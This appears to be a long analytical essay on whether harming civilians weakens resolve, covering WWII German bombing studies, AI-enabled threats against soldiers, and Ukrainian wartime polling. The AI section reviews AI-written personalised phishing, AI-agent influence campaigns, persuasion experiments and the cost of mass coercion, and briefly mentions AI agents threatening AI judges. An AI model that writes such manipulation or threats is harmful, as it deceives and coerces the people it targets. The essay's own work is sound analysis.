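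The other experiment used wind. A strong wind cuts a bomber's range whichever way it blows, because a tailwind on the way out becomes a headwind on the way home, so on windy days the Allies tended to bomb nearer towns. The researchers predicted each town's bombing from the wind and the town's distance from London, added up the predictions by month, and checked whether new resistance cases followed. Doubling the predicted tonnage went with 4.8 per cent more cases. Future raids did not predict resistance, as expected if the bombing was the cause. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the same team put the range across all its methods at 4.8 to 19 per cent.

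The direction of this effect is more trustworthy than its size. More than 99 per cent of the 22,464 combinations of town and month in the data have no new case. Since zero has no logarithm, the researchers added one to every count before taking logs. With counts this low, a coefficient of 0.048 doesn't translate into 4.8 per cent more cases. A simpler version of the test, which records only whether a town had any new case that month, gives a coefficient of 0.038. Taken literally, these coefficients mean that doubling the bombs would add two to four percentage points to a monthly chance that was normally below one per cent, making resistance several times as common.

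An effect that large should show up in a plain month-by-month comparison of the bombed towns, but Adena and colleagues ran one and found no effect. They think the Allies bombed important cities earliest, when raids were still light, and that resistance was growing faster in those cities, which would hide the effect. They may be right, but the wind alone never came near to doubling the bombing of a typical town, so the headline figure extrapolates far beyond the data. The comparison at the edge of the bombers' range also has a weakness, because towns just inside the line may have been larger than those just outside, although the difference could be chance and the result looks similar per head of population.

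Court records also depend on the police, because resistance leads to a prosecution only if an informer or a policeman notices it. Adena and colleagues found that arrests rose by about 8 per cent in the month after a raid, although this estimate is shaky. Suppose that one person in each of two towns starts distributing leaflets in March, and that only one of the towns is bombed. If the police there are more alert in April and catch their leafleter, while the other is not caught, the data show more resistance in the bombed town even though resistance was the same in both.

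The researchers tested whether differences in policing could explain the result. Adjusting for the number of arrests in the same month hardly changed their estimate. They also divided Berlin into 1,479 small squares, reasoning that the Gestapo was about equally active across a single city, and found more cases in the most heavily damaged squares. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the police may well have watched some districts more closely than others.

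Even if the estimates are right, they describe a tiny minority. The court tried fewer than 2,000 of these people in two years, in a country of about 70 million. Adena and colleagues think that bombing mainly moved people who already opposed the regime to act, which fits what the Survey found about opposition groups in the bombed cities. The regime survived because the Gestapo could deal with resistance on this scale, as Adena and colleagues also argue. Their study therefore supports the claim that suffering can produce dissent, but it doesn't answer Pape's objection to Douhet's claim that suffering makes governments give in.

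Other researchers may still reduce these doubts. The study has circulated as a discussion paper since 2020, with the latest version dated 2021, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a detailed reply.

### Bombs and the BBC

The same study suggests that people need some way to interpret the bombing. The BBC broadcast in German throughout the war, and by 1944 it guessed that 10 to 15 million Germans were listening, although they risked prison. It reported British defeats as well as victories, which gave Germans a reason to believe it. Germans could also check what each side told them against the raids themselves. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had boasted that people could call him Meier if a single bomb fell on Berlin, and later in the war Berliners called the air-raid sirens "Meier's trumpets".

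Adena and colleagues used the position and power of BBC transmitters and the shape of the land to estimate how well each town could receive the BBC. Increasing signal strength by one standard deviation raised resistance by only 0.3 per cent on its own. Doubling the bombing was associated with 8.3 per cent more resistance where reception was best, but had almost no effect where it was worst. They calculated that if signal strength had been one standard deviation higher, a quarter fewer bombs would have produced as much resistance as the actual campaign did.

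The link between radio and bombing is one of the less certain results, since it is statistically significant only at the most lenient of the usual thresholds. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020), a study of occupied Italy, also suggests a different explanation for the radio's effect. It used sunspots, which change how far radio signals travel, to isolate the effect of the BBC. The broadcasts greatly increased violence against the occupiers and their Fascist allies by helping resistance groups to coordinate, but had no lasting effect on people's motivation. Germany had few organised groups left to coordinate, so the radio there is more likely to have worked by persuading people that the war was lost.

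### What bombing did to fighter pilots

Adena and colleagues also studied 352 German fighter pilots, all with more than five victories. They compared how many Allied aircraft each pilot claimed per month before and after bombers first hit his home town. This is the closest historians have come to measuring how harm at home affects soldiers in the field. The researchers chose pilots because nobody can supervise a man in an air battle, so his results depend heavily on how hard he tries.

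These pilots averaged 1.9 victories a month. After the first raid on their home towns, the rate fell by between 10 and 30 per cent. The smallest estimate comes from a comparison that ignores differences in ability between pilots. Another compares each man with his own earlier record and allows for the date, squadron, aircraft type and front (eastern or western). It gives a fall of 0.42 victories a month, about a fifth. If the raids had no effect, chance would produce a fall at least that large a little less than one time in ten.

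The researchers also built a comparison group for each affected pilot from others whose scores had moved in the same way until his town was hit. The gap in scores opened as soon as the town was hit and lasted around 20 months, reaching almost two aircraft a month at its widest. Repeated raids mattered more than the first few. The table shows the change in a pilot's monthly victories by the number of raids on his town and how far away he was based.

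| Raids on home town so far | All pilots | Based over 250 km away | Based over 750 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | −0.37 | −0.19 (could be chance) | −0.35 (could be chance) |
| 6 to 15 | −0.59 | −0.61 | −1.18 |
| 16 or more | −0.91 | −1.00 | −1.82 |

A pilot based near home might have flown badly because the raids disrupted his own airfield. That disruption does not explain the pattern, since the later falls in performance were at least as large among pilots stationed far away. But the first five raids had no clear effect on those distant pilots, so if fear for their families was the cause, it took a long run of attacks to have a clear effect.

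The pilots whose towns had been bombed were also a quarter to more than 40 per cent less likely to die or otherwise drop out of combat, depending on the method. Fewer victories and fewer deaths suggest that these men were taking fewer risks. Pilots who were too distressed to concentrate would probably have died at a higher rate than others. Adena and colleagues conclude that the bombing reduced the pilots' motivation.

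The result could have other explanations. The records count victories per month, not per flight, so a pilot who went on compassionate leave or moved to a desk job would look like one who had stopped trying. Pilots' scores also responded strongly to things unrelated to home. Voth, who also worked on the bombing study, found with two colleagues (2026) that German pilots shot down more aircraft as they approached eligibility for a medal and fewer once they had it. An ace who won his medal around the time of the raids would show a decline that the bombing did not cause, though this would have to happen to many men at once to explain the whole result. The bombing study also used each pilot's birthplace because it lacked data on where his family lived. Some families would have moved, so this probably weakens the measured effect.

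Aces are also unusual soldiers, and I expect the effect on most other soldiers to be smaller. An ace could choose whether to attack or turn for home, a choice that an infantryman with a sergeant behind him did not have. Ordinary conscripts might have lost the will to fight sooner, since aces were skilled, famous and, on average, well disposed to the regime, but I expect the pilots' freedom to matter more.

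Soviet evidence from the Eastern Front points the same way. Talibova, Rozenas and Zhukov (2025), in *Fighting for Tyranny*, used Red Army personnel records to compare soldiers from places that had suffered more and less under Stalin's repression before the war. Men from the harder-hit places were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but they won fewer decorations for bravery. Fear had made them more obedient but less likely to take initiative. The parallel is loose because the harm came from their own government, but it suggests how German pilots could perform worse while the German army kept fighting.

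From 1943 officers regularly reported that men came back from home leave depressed by what they had seen, yet most units kept fighting until the Allies overran them. Adena and colleagues estimate that the bombing of home towns reduced these 352 pilots' victories by 1,006 between 1942 and 1944, less than 4 per cent of all the aircraft they shot down in the war. If all German fighter pilots had reacted in the same way, the reduction would have been about 2,775 victories, or 5 per cent of the total. Because these men's home towns were actually bombed, the figures are something like an upper bound for the effect of threats alone.

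The raids probably hurt the German army more by drawing its weapons away from the front. Nazi leaders remembered the revolt that had helped to end the First World War and were determined to protect the cities. By 1944 they had 12,000 heavy guns and more than 400,000 people in anti-aircraft units across Germany, and over half of the front-line fighter force was defending the country against air attack. Most German army units had little air cover from 1943 onwards. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the bombers were also hitting factories and railways. But to the extent that the regime was guarding against a collapse in morale, bombing civilians weakened the army even though no revolt happened.

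## Whether AI turns personal threats into a stronger weapon

The German pilots who shot down fewer aircraft after raids on their home towns were reacting to real bombing, which required fleets of aircraft. Michelson, the retired colonel who wrote for CEPA about nearly free attacks on junior soldiers, thinks an adversary could soon put similar pressure on a soldier using only personal data and AI.

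Most of what Michelson describes is harm, not threats. A soldier might lose access to a bank account while bills pile up. Offensive posts in the soldier's name, or faked messages, might drive friends away. An adversary might invent an allegation of misconduct, which he thinks is especially dangerous because it can flag the soldier as a security risk. Even if investigators eventually cleared all of this up, he argues, it would take time and energy that a soldier at war can't spare.

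He expects attacks on families to do the most damage. For a century the United States has fought overseas with little risk to soldiers' relatives, and most Western armies now rely on volunteers, for whom he thinks such attacks would be "a crippling moral blow". He also expects adversaries to send civilians tailored messages that feed the doubts of people who already want to stay out of foreign wars. Much of his case rests on asking why an adversary wouldn't try.

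The point about volunteers is the strongest part of the argument. German and Japanese civilians kept going to work partly because the police could make them, but nobody can force a volunteer to sign on for another term. Threats would mainly hurt recruitment and re-enlistment, though, so an adversary who wanted to stop a war already under way might wait a long time for them to work.

### Where the idea came from

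The idea took shape in official American work that Michelson doesn't cite. In November 2022 the Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at West Point, and the US Secret Service brought soldiers, agents, academics and technology workers together for two days in Austin, Texas. They invented more than 30 stories about microtargeting, which means using personal data to write messages for a narrow audience or a single person. *Microtargeting Unmasked*, by Lindsay, Brown and colleagues, draws its findings from these stories and from interviews with experts.

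In one story, hackers working for a state steal the identity and savings of a bank chairman's wife and ruin her reputation with faked recordings. She kills herself, which destroys her husband's political career, and people later come to believe the attack was retaliation for American economic sanctions. Lindsay and colleagues expected adversaries to use proxy punishment, going after relatives and friends whenever the important person was out of reach. They also expected adversaries to attack ordinary soldiers and "their loved ones" in order to weaken the fighting force's resolve.

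These stories show what well-informed people feared, but as fiction they can't show that the method works. Lindsay and colleagues write that microtargeting has proven highly effective at persuading consumers and voters, but they concede that there is intense debate about whether the most famous example, Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in 2016, had any effect.

The data needed to make threats personal is available. The Army Cyber Institute's *Death by a Thousand Cuts* reports that researchers at Duke University bought records on American service members and their families from commercial data brokers, legally and at low cost. It warns that such data could help someone without the resources of a state do physical harm. It also notes that neither the Army nor the Defense Department had checked how accurate the records were.

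### The sceptics

The opposing view has to be pieced together from writers who mostly weren't discussing soldiers. Researchers who study persuasion doubt that knowing more about a person makes a message much more convincing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) concluded that AI's power to persuade will probably come more from how developers train and instruct the models than from personalisation.

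Investigators who track propaganda say people ignore most of it. In its first report on covert influence operations, OpenAI concluded that they were "still struggling with the old problem" of reaching real people (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024). Some of the little genuine attention they got came from users pointing out that the accounts were fake.

The remaining objection goes back to Schelling, who held that a threat works because the victim believes pain is coming. On this view, software could send a soldier's mother any number of well-written threats, but they would have little effect if the sender had no means of hurting her.

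### Whether tailoring changes minds

The experiment people most often cite for the power of tailoring is weaker evidence than it looked. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

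GPT-4 with the six facts was the most persuasive, with 81 per cent higher odds of bringing a participant into closer agreement than a human debater without them. Human debaters gained nothing from the facts. GPT-4 without the facts had 22 per cent higher odds than the human debaters, a difference that could easily be chance.

That seems to show that personal data made the difference, as Salvi and colleagues originally concluded. In September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* (2026) to fix a calculation error in the comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data. The estimated advantage from the data is 49 per cent higher odds, but the plausible range runs from 3 per cent lower to 128 per cent higher. The study still shows that an AI with personal data beat human debaters, but whether the data was the reason remains open.

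The AI's advantage over human debaters was also smaller, and could have been due to chance, on topics where people held strong opinions. A soldier's loyalty to a unit is presumably stronger than a view about school uniforms.

Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect a small effect from personalisation. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on such information, along with facts about people's age, gender and politics. Across all the methods, personalisation increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points, and no single method increased it by more than one point.

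By comparison, telling the model to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 8.3 points, and telling it to pack in facts and evidence raised that to 10.6. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so knowing the listener had about the same effect as one or two more facts. The instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

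This fits Salvi's corrected result, because a study of 900 people could not have detected such a small gain. It is also good evidence against the idea that AI can find a uniquely powerful way to persuade each person. But the models had mostly political and demographic facts, not details such as where someone's children went to school, and their messages weren't meant to frighten anyone.

Hackenburg also found that a conversation with the AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and that more than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. This supports Michelson more than the sceptics, because software can hold thousands of long conversations at once and a person can't. If AI makes personal pressure stronger, its ability to keep up that pressure may matter more than the personal detail.

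Studies of personalisation in other kinds of message have had mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations, and personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did consistently worse than generic ones, which is a problem for anyone relying on brokers' records of unknown accuracy. There is also little research on tailoring by AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested it.

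### Tricking people by name

Phishing, which tricks people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password, is closer to what a hostile state would do, and researchers can measure it by what people do instead of what they say. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on about 7,700 university employees, run as part of the university's security training. Some received a generic email, and others received one that an AI had written for them using public information about them. A security researcher wrote 100 more by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

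About 10 per cent of people clicked on the AI-tailored emails, compared with 3.9 per cent for the generic ones and 24.2 per cent for those written by hand. Czybik and colleagues therefore report that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate. But the generic emails went mostly to employees with no public information, who may differ from people with an online presence. About 600 people with public information also got generic emails, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives the click rates.

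| Public information about the employee | AI-tailored | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | not sent | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| A little | 12.7 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Some | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| A lot | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Among people with some public information, generic emails got clicks from about 6 per cent on average. Tailoring therefore raised the rate by roughly three-quarters, a clear gain but well short of tripling it. Among the people with the most public information, tailoring added almost nothing, although each generic figure in the lower three rows rests on only about 100 people. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more information to draw on, they paraphrased and moved away from the concrete details, so the emails became less personal. This result conflicts with Michelson's assumption that more data means more power over the individual.

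This gives the sceptics little support, though, because the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card and the employees had been warned to expect fake emails. The hand-written messages got 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, which is only a rough estimate of their click rate but shows how much room the models have to improve. Newer models would probably close some of that gap.

The trial also gives some evidence on whether people learn to discount messages. In 2024 the university sent its staff fake password warnings, which fooled 5 to 7 per cent of them. A similar email in the new trial fooled 4.1 per cent. Czybik and colleagues think the training may have helped, though holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop. People seem to get better at spotting a trick they have seen before, but some still fall for an email about their own work.

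The other large phishing study of 2026 measured impressions instead of behaviour. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, had five AI models write nearly 18,000 emails based on the public posts of 200 Instagram users. For ethical reasons, they sent none to the users. 70 Americans rated either a sample of 35 or the same number of real phishing emails, along with some harmless ones.

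On a five-point scale of suspicion, the AI emails averaged 2.75, the real phishing emails 4.44, and harmless emails rated by the same people 3.11. But the harmless emails came from the archive of Enron, a collapsed energy company, and a stranger's office email can easily look odd out of context. The raters were also not the people the AI emails described, so they couldn't notice a wrong detail. A typical AI email contained only one or two details from the user's own posts, and the models had invented most of the other names and places.

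Ratings like these are a poor guide to behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of AI arguments that adapt to the listener, describes experiments in which varying a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they donated. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues have shown that AI can write a personal email that strangers find plausible, but Czybik's field trial is better evidence of how often such an email would fool the person it describes.

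### Campaigns that hardly anyone noticed

Hostile governments have already used AI on a large scale, mostly to influence the public rather than named people. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian campaign that invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the network posted more after the war between the United States and Iran began that year. The operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments in bulk, which appeared to attract little attention.

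Earlier Iranian efforts had done no better. OpenAI (2025) reported that typical posts by another network got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in the same October report was more successful. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know that Russians were behind it. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Here AI supported an organisation with real employees, who had done much of its research themselves.

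OpenAI can only report what happens on its own systems, and it has an interest in telling the public that its tools do limited harm. Other operators don't depend on OpenAI. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported on a New York Times investigation into campaigns that Iran, China and a Tel Aviv company ran with almost no human involvement. Software agents opened fake profiles, wrote posts and answered other users. The agents used freely available Chinese models that the operators could run on their own computers, so no company could cut them off.

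Low view counts are also weaker evidence of failure for threats than for propaganda, because a threat needs to reach only one person, who may have good reason to take it seriously. An operation that OpenAI exposed in February 2026 comes closer to Michelson's forecast. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) describes Chinese efforts to silence critics at home and abroad, in which thousands of fake accounts reported dissidents' accounts to social-media companies. If a company responds by suspending a critic, the operators have harmed a particular person without going near them.

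### What a threat needs that a trick does not

Phishing works only if the target doesn't realise what is happening. In Czybik's trial, the few people who answered a survey after clicking said they had felt hardly any pressure to do so. But a threat has to be noticed, believed and connected to something the target can do. The suspicion that protects people from tricks may not protect them from threats, because a parent who thinks a threatening message is probably a bluff can still lie awake worrying about it.

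The persuasion experiments are no closer to testing personal threats. Their participants had nothing to lose by changing their answer, and they could forget the conversation afterwards. In Salvi's study, people who thought they were debating a machine moved further towards their opponent's position than people who thought they were debating a human. A threat seems unlikely to work better when people think it comes from a machine, since a machine can't turn up at their door. Deserting or refusing to re-enlist also has far more serious consequences than moving a slider or clicking a link.

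No published experiment appears to have tested AI-written threats on people, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one. The closest experiment is *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), in which AI agents threatened other AI agents that were judging their work. The judges that refused to comply usually named the threat and dismissed it as irrelevant.

Pape's equation can help us think about the missing evidence if we treat one soldier as the "target". Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in the army is worth 50 to the soldier and that serious harm to a child would count as a loss of 10,000. Leaving then becomes the better choice if the soldier sees more than a half of one per cent chance of that harm and believes that leaving would prevent it. This is the best argument for taking even doubtful threats seriously.

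The same arithmetic limits a sender who threatens too many people. Suppose a hostile state could harm only ten families. If it threatened 100 soldiers, each would face a one in ten chance that their family would be harmed, far above what is needed. If it used AI to threaten 100,000, the chance would be one in 10,000, and the expected harm to each would be a thousand times smaller. Soldiers wouldn't know these figures, and the first wave of messages might frighten many of them. But they would talk to each other, and after a few months in which almost no families had been harmed, most would have reason to discount the next message.

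Victims may also infer less from personal details when threats are cheap to write. When a letter named a soldier's daughter, the soldier could infer that the sender had gone to some trouble and might go further. That inference is weaker once people know that software can include such details for a few cents. Details that also help someone act, such as a home address, remain frightening however the sender got them.

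### What AI makes cheaper

Czybik and colleagues put the cost of an AI-tailored email at about three cents and the time at 45 seconds, compared with seven minutes for the researcher. According to The Debrief, a science news site, another group of phishing researchers estimated that AI could make attacks on around 10,000 people up to 50 times more profitable. Fraud can make money even if 90 per cent of people ignore the message, because the money taken from the rest covers the cost.

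A coercer also has to pay for the means to carry out the threats. The table compares one human caller with one AI system, each contacting 10,000 people once. The times and the AI cost come from the phishing trial. The caller's wage of $20 an hour and the cost of $5,000 for any act against someone in person are assumptions.

| | One human caller | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Time to contact 10,000 people | 29 working weeks | 5 days |
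| Cost of contacting them | $23,300 | $300 |
| Total cost if the sender also acts against 10 of them | $73,300 | $50,300 |
| Total cost if the sender also acts against 100 of them | $523,300 | $500,300 |

The AI system cuts the cost of contacting people by a factor of about 78. But if the sender has to act against one person in a thousand to be believed, the whole campaign costs only about a third less, and if it has to act against one in a hundred, about 4 per cent less. The $5,000 cost of acting against one person is a guess, and the data that the Army Cyber Institute worried about could lower it. But the more the threats depend on somebody acting in person, the less it matters that AI can write them for almost nothing.

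Michelson's version largely avoids this problem, because the harms he describes are digital. If software can damage a reputation or lock someone out of an account as easily as it can send a message, the sender can carry out many threats at once. The limit would then be how well defenders respond. Banks can reverse transfers, and a commander who has already seen several forged allegations against the same unit will probably be slower to believe the next one. How quickly they learn would matter a great deal, because a soldier under false suspicion can be out of action for weeks before anyone works out what happened.

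## What bombing has done to public resolve in Ukraine, Iran and Russia

Ukraine offers the best modern evidence on whether suffering hardens a public or wears it down. Unlike the volunteers in those persuasion experiments, Ukrainians have been under attack since February 2022, and researchers have questioned them repeatedly during the bombing. American interviewers reached the Germans and Japanese only after their defeat.

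### Ready to endure "as long as necessary"

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) regularly phones about a thousand adults and asks how much longer they are ready to endure the war. Respondents can choose a few months to half a year, one year, or as long as necessary. The table shows the share who chose "as long as necessary" in each 2026 poll.

| Poll | Per cent |
|---|---|
| 23–29 January | 65 |
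| Mid-February | 52 |
| 1–8 March | 54 |
| April | 48 |
| 20 July – 3 August | 61 |
| September | 62 |
| 8–16 October | 62 |
| 16–25 October | 63 |
| 21 November – 2 December | 55 |

With samples of this size, two polls have to differ by about six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall in February, the recovery by July and the fall in December were all large enough, but the small movements in between were not.

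The share of Ukrainians ready to endure was highest in the worst weeks of winter, when it should have been lowest if bombing wore people down directly. In late January, Russian strikes on power stations had left people without heat and light in severe cold. *Ready for further resistance* (2026), by the Ukrainian defence ministry's news service, ArmyInform, put the share at 72 per cent in Kyiv and 58 per cent in the east. Only 20 per cent of people thought the war would be over by the middle of the year, down from 33 per cent the previous autumn (Ukrainska Pravda, *Fewer Ukrainians now believe war will end in first half of 2026*, 2026).

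The fall came within the next three weeks. UNN's *Every second Ukrainian is ready to endure the war* (2026) reports that it happened mainly among people who were already leaning towards a difficult exchange over the Donetsk region. The fall may also have been a delayed effect of the winter. In March, Ukrainska Pravda's *Fewer Ukrainians now willing to endure war* (2026) reported that Anton Grushetskyi, the executive director of KIIS, thought the decline might be temporary because a similar one in the first half of 2025 had reversed. Aris's *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds* (2026) describes the recovery that followed, after a spring that included an anti-conscription riot in Lviv.

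KIIS has drawn a bolder conclusion from the recovery, that Russia's strikes on Kyiv had the opposite effect to the one Russia wanted (Grushetskyi 2026, *Ukraine's actions in the event of Russian attempts*). Russia had been firing ballistic missiles at the city since April, and over the same months the share of people there who were ready to endure rose from 61 to 69 per cent. But the regional figures KIIS published later in the year don't support the conclusion very well.

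| Region | April | July–August | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv city | 61 | 69 | +8 |
| West | 49 | 60 | +11 |
| Centre and north | 46 | 62 | +16 |
| Lower Dnipro | 47 | 59 | +12 |
| South | 46 | 52 | +6 |

Readiness rose in every region, but less in Kyiv than in three of the other four. The missiles falling on the capital therefore probably did not cause the 13-point national rise, although Russia was bombing the other regions too, so they are not a clean comparison group. The Kyiv figure is also uncertain, because if about a tenth of the respondents lived there, a change of up to 15 points between two polls could be chance.

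The share of Ukrainians ready to endure the war hardly changed in the autumn, even though Russian attacks grew heavier and Ukraine quarrelled with Washington. Doluda (2026), in *Despite intensified Russian attacks, 62% of Ukrainians ready to endure war*, noted that the September result was about the same as the summer one, although Russia had begun using jet-powered drones. Mukhina (2026), in *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas*, presented 62 per cent in early October as a rise after the United States eased sanctions on Russia and cut the intelligence it gave Ukraine. Since the September figure was also 62 per cent, American pressure seems to have had no detectable effect on the poll results.

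The share of Ukrainians who were fully confident that Ukraine would win fell from 60 per cent in July to 47 per cent in September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *79% expect Ukraine to win, but confidence declines* (2026). But readiness to endure did not change. Many people were prepared to go on without being sure of the result, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that treats resolve as a simple product of expected success.

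The share of Ukrainians willing to endure "as long as necessary" then dropped to 55 per cent in the poll that ended on 2 December. Grushetskyi (2026), in *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*, points out that most of the people who left this group became undecided rather than choosing a shorter limit. The undecided rose from between 11 and 13 per cent in October to 18 per cent, while those who would endure for only a few months or half a year rose from 21 to 24 per cent, which could be chance. Grushetskyi lists the Russian campaign against civilians, events at home and abroad, and the start of winter with its power cuts as possible causes, but KIIS cannot separate their effects.

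The regional results for December are as hard to interpret as those for the summer. In Kyiv, readiness to endure the war fell from 76 to 63 per cent and the undecided rose from 7 to 22 per cent, while in the east readiness rose from 47 or 48 per cent to 56 (h.ua, *Готовність терпіти війну знизилася до 55%*, 2026). The east had been the region least willing to continue armed resistance in October, when KIIS asked what Ukraine should do if Russia cut off electricity, heating and sewage in winter. Only 58 per cent there favoured continuing, compared with 76 per cent nationally, and 24 per cent favoured complying with Russia's demands (Grushetskyi, *Russian strikes on Ukraine, Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries*, 2026).

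KIIS asked a similar question in October 2022, after the first big attacks on the power grid, and 86 per cent wanted to fight on. The fall to 76 or 77 per cent suggests that resolve has weakened somewhat over four years, but the wording of the question changed. In 2022 the alternative was to start negotiating, even if that meant concessions. In 2026 it was to accept any Russian demand, even if that looked like defeat, which should have led more people to choose fighting on. But the 2026 wording also included a reminder that some people would have to live without heating, which may have had the opposite effect.

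### How far to trust a poll taken under fire

People surveyed by phone in wartime may not say what they think. *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, discusses this problem. When KIIS asked people whether an acquaintance trusted President Zelensky, the figure was 53 per cent, compared with 61 per cent when it asked about their own trust. If answers to the endurance question were biased by the same amount, the true figure for December would be below half. That bias would not explain the fall since October, though, unless people had also become franker in those few weeks.

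Polls also miss whole groups, including refugees abroad, and these omissions bias the results in different directions. OSW lists front-line soldiers, many of whom strongly support continuing the war, and people living close to the fighting, who are probably more tired of it. Re: Russia, an analysis site, adds that many people who doubted Ukraine's chances have left the country, and that the most Russian-leaning areas are under occupation and cannot be polled. Among the people KIIS reached in its late-summer poll, 85 per cent of serving soldiers and veterans wanted to fight on through the blackouts, compared with 77 per cent of everyone else.

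Rickard, Toal and colleagues (2023), in *Polling during war*, tried to measure how much people missing from wartime polls could change the results. They interviewed 2,212 Ukrainians face to face in December 2019 and re-interviewed 429 of them by telephone in October 2022. People from Luhansk, Donetsk and Kherson were among the most likely to be missing from the second survey, and only 16 per cent of respondents there had favoured joining NATO in 2019. The researchers then filled in the missing answers under different assumptions about how the invasion had changed people's minds, and estimated support for NATO membership ranged from 57 to more than 90 per cent.

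More reassuringly, they also found that within the territory the government still held, people with Russian-speaking backgrounds were about as likely as everyone else to take part in the second survey. Volodymyr Paniotto of KIIS also argues that survey errors have grown during the war but do not put the main results in question (Paniotto (2024), in *Methods for Data Quality Assessment in Wartime. Surveys in Ukraine*). He is judging his own firm's work, but his argument is reasonable for changes in resolve over a few months, since the same kinds of people are missing from each survey. The exact level of resolve is much less certain.

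### Whether being bombed changes a person's mind

Data on individuals can show whether the people who suffer most are the ones who change, which a national average can't. For *Russia's attacks on civilians strengthen Ukrainian resistance* (2023), Bartusevičius, van Leeuwen and colleagues surveyed 1,081 people aged 18 to 55 in towns of at least 50,000 in March 2022, and 811 of them again in April. Each person reported how often in the previous two weeks Russian forces had attacked them, their family and friends, or people they knew. They also rated how likely they were to resist in four ways, from caring for victims to fighting in open battle.

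People who reported more attacks were more willing to resist, but they may have differed from the others to begin with. So Bartusevičius and colleagues also checked whether a person's willingness changed between the two surveys as attacks on them became more or less frequent. This effect was much smaller. If someone went from no attacks to the most frequent category, their willingness would rise by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of one step on the survey's seven-point questions. The plausible range ran from zero to 0.11. The clearest effect, about half a step, was on willingness to join combat in fortified defence positions.

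This is good evidence that attacks did not frighten people out of resisting, but only weak evidence that they made people much keener to resist. The surveys also cover only the first weeks of the invasion and probably missed many people who had already fled abroad or were stuck in the heaviest fighting. People who found the danger unbearable were more likely to be missed.

Exposure to violence has had mixed effects on whether people would accept a peace deal, which is a separate question from whether they are willing to fight. *Red lines versus negotiables* (Getmansky, Grushetsky and colleagues, 2025; Grushetsky is the KIIS director) surveyed the same 1,729 people online twice in July 2022, two weeks apart. Those who had experienced more violence in between became somewhat more open to peace terms, including independence for the separatist regions in the east, a smaller army and giving up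 on the European Union. Going from the lowest to the highest level of exposure raised openness by about 10 points out of 100. Seeing wounded people had the most consistent effect, and hearing gunfire also affected openness to the peace terms.

Getmansky and colleagues asked telephone samples of Ukrainians in July 2022 and May 2023 about a hypothetical agreement under which Russia would stop all violence, withdraw to the lines of February 2022 and recognise Ukraine. Support fell from about 60 to about 50 per cent. People who knew an above-average number of the dead were 5.6 percentage points less likely to support the agreement than those who knew fewer, which suggests that grief made people less willing to settle. But even if everyone had moved from the second group to the first, that would account for only a little over half of the fall. Hearing gunfire and knowing injured people made no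 difference to support.

The timing offers another explanation. In May 2023 Ukrainians were waiting for a counter-offensive that many expected to succeed, and in the July 2022 data, people who rated their own army highly against Russia's were less willing to settle. The offensive failed, and between May and November 2023 the share of Ukrainians who favoured negotiating rose from 33 to 42 per cent. By December the share ready to give up territory had risen from 10 to 19 per cent. Russian air strikes had continued throughout, so news from the front more likely explains the change.

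The most direct natural experiment on the effect of air strikes is newer and less complete. *Bombing to Lose*, a 2026 conference paper by Kyzym from the University of Gothenburg, combines fourteen rounds of national surveys with the locations of reported strikes on civilian infrastructure. It compares people interviewed just before a strike in their area with people interviewed just after. Whether someone was interviewed before or after should have nothing to do with their opinions, so if the two groups answer differently, the strike is the likely cause. The paper tentatively finds that strikes lowered support for giving up territory.

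The published summary does not include the size of the effect. The method assumes that the same sorts of people answer the phone before and after a strike, which may not hold if the most frightened have left to stay with relatives. It also measures only a strike's short-run effect on people nearby.

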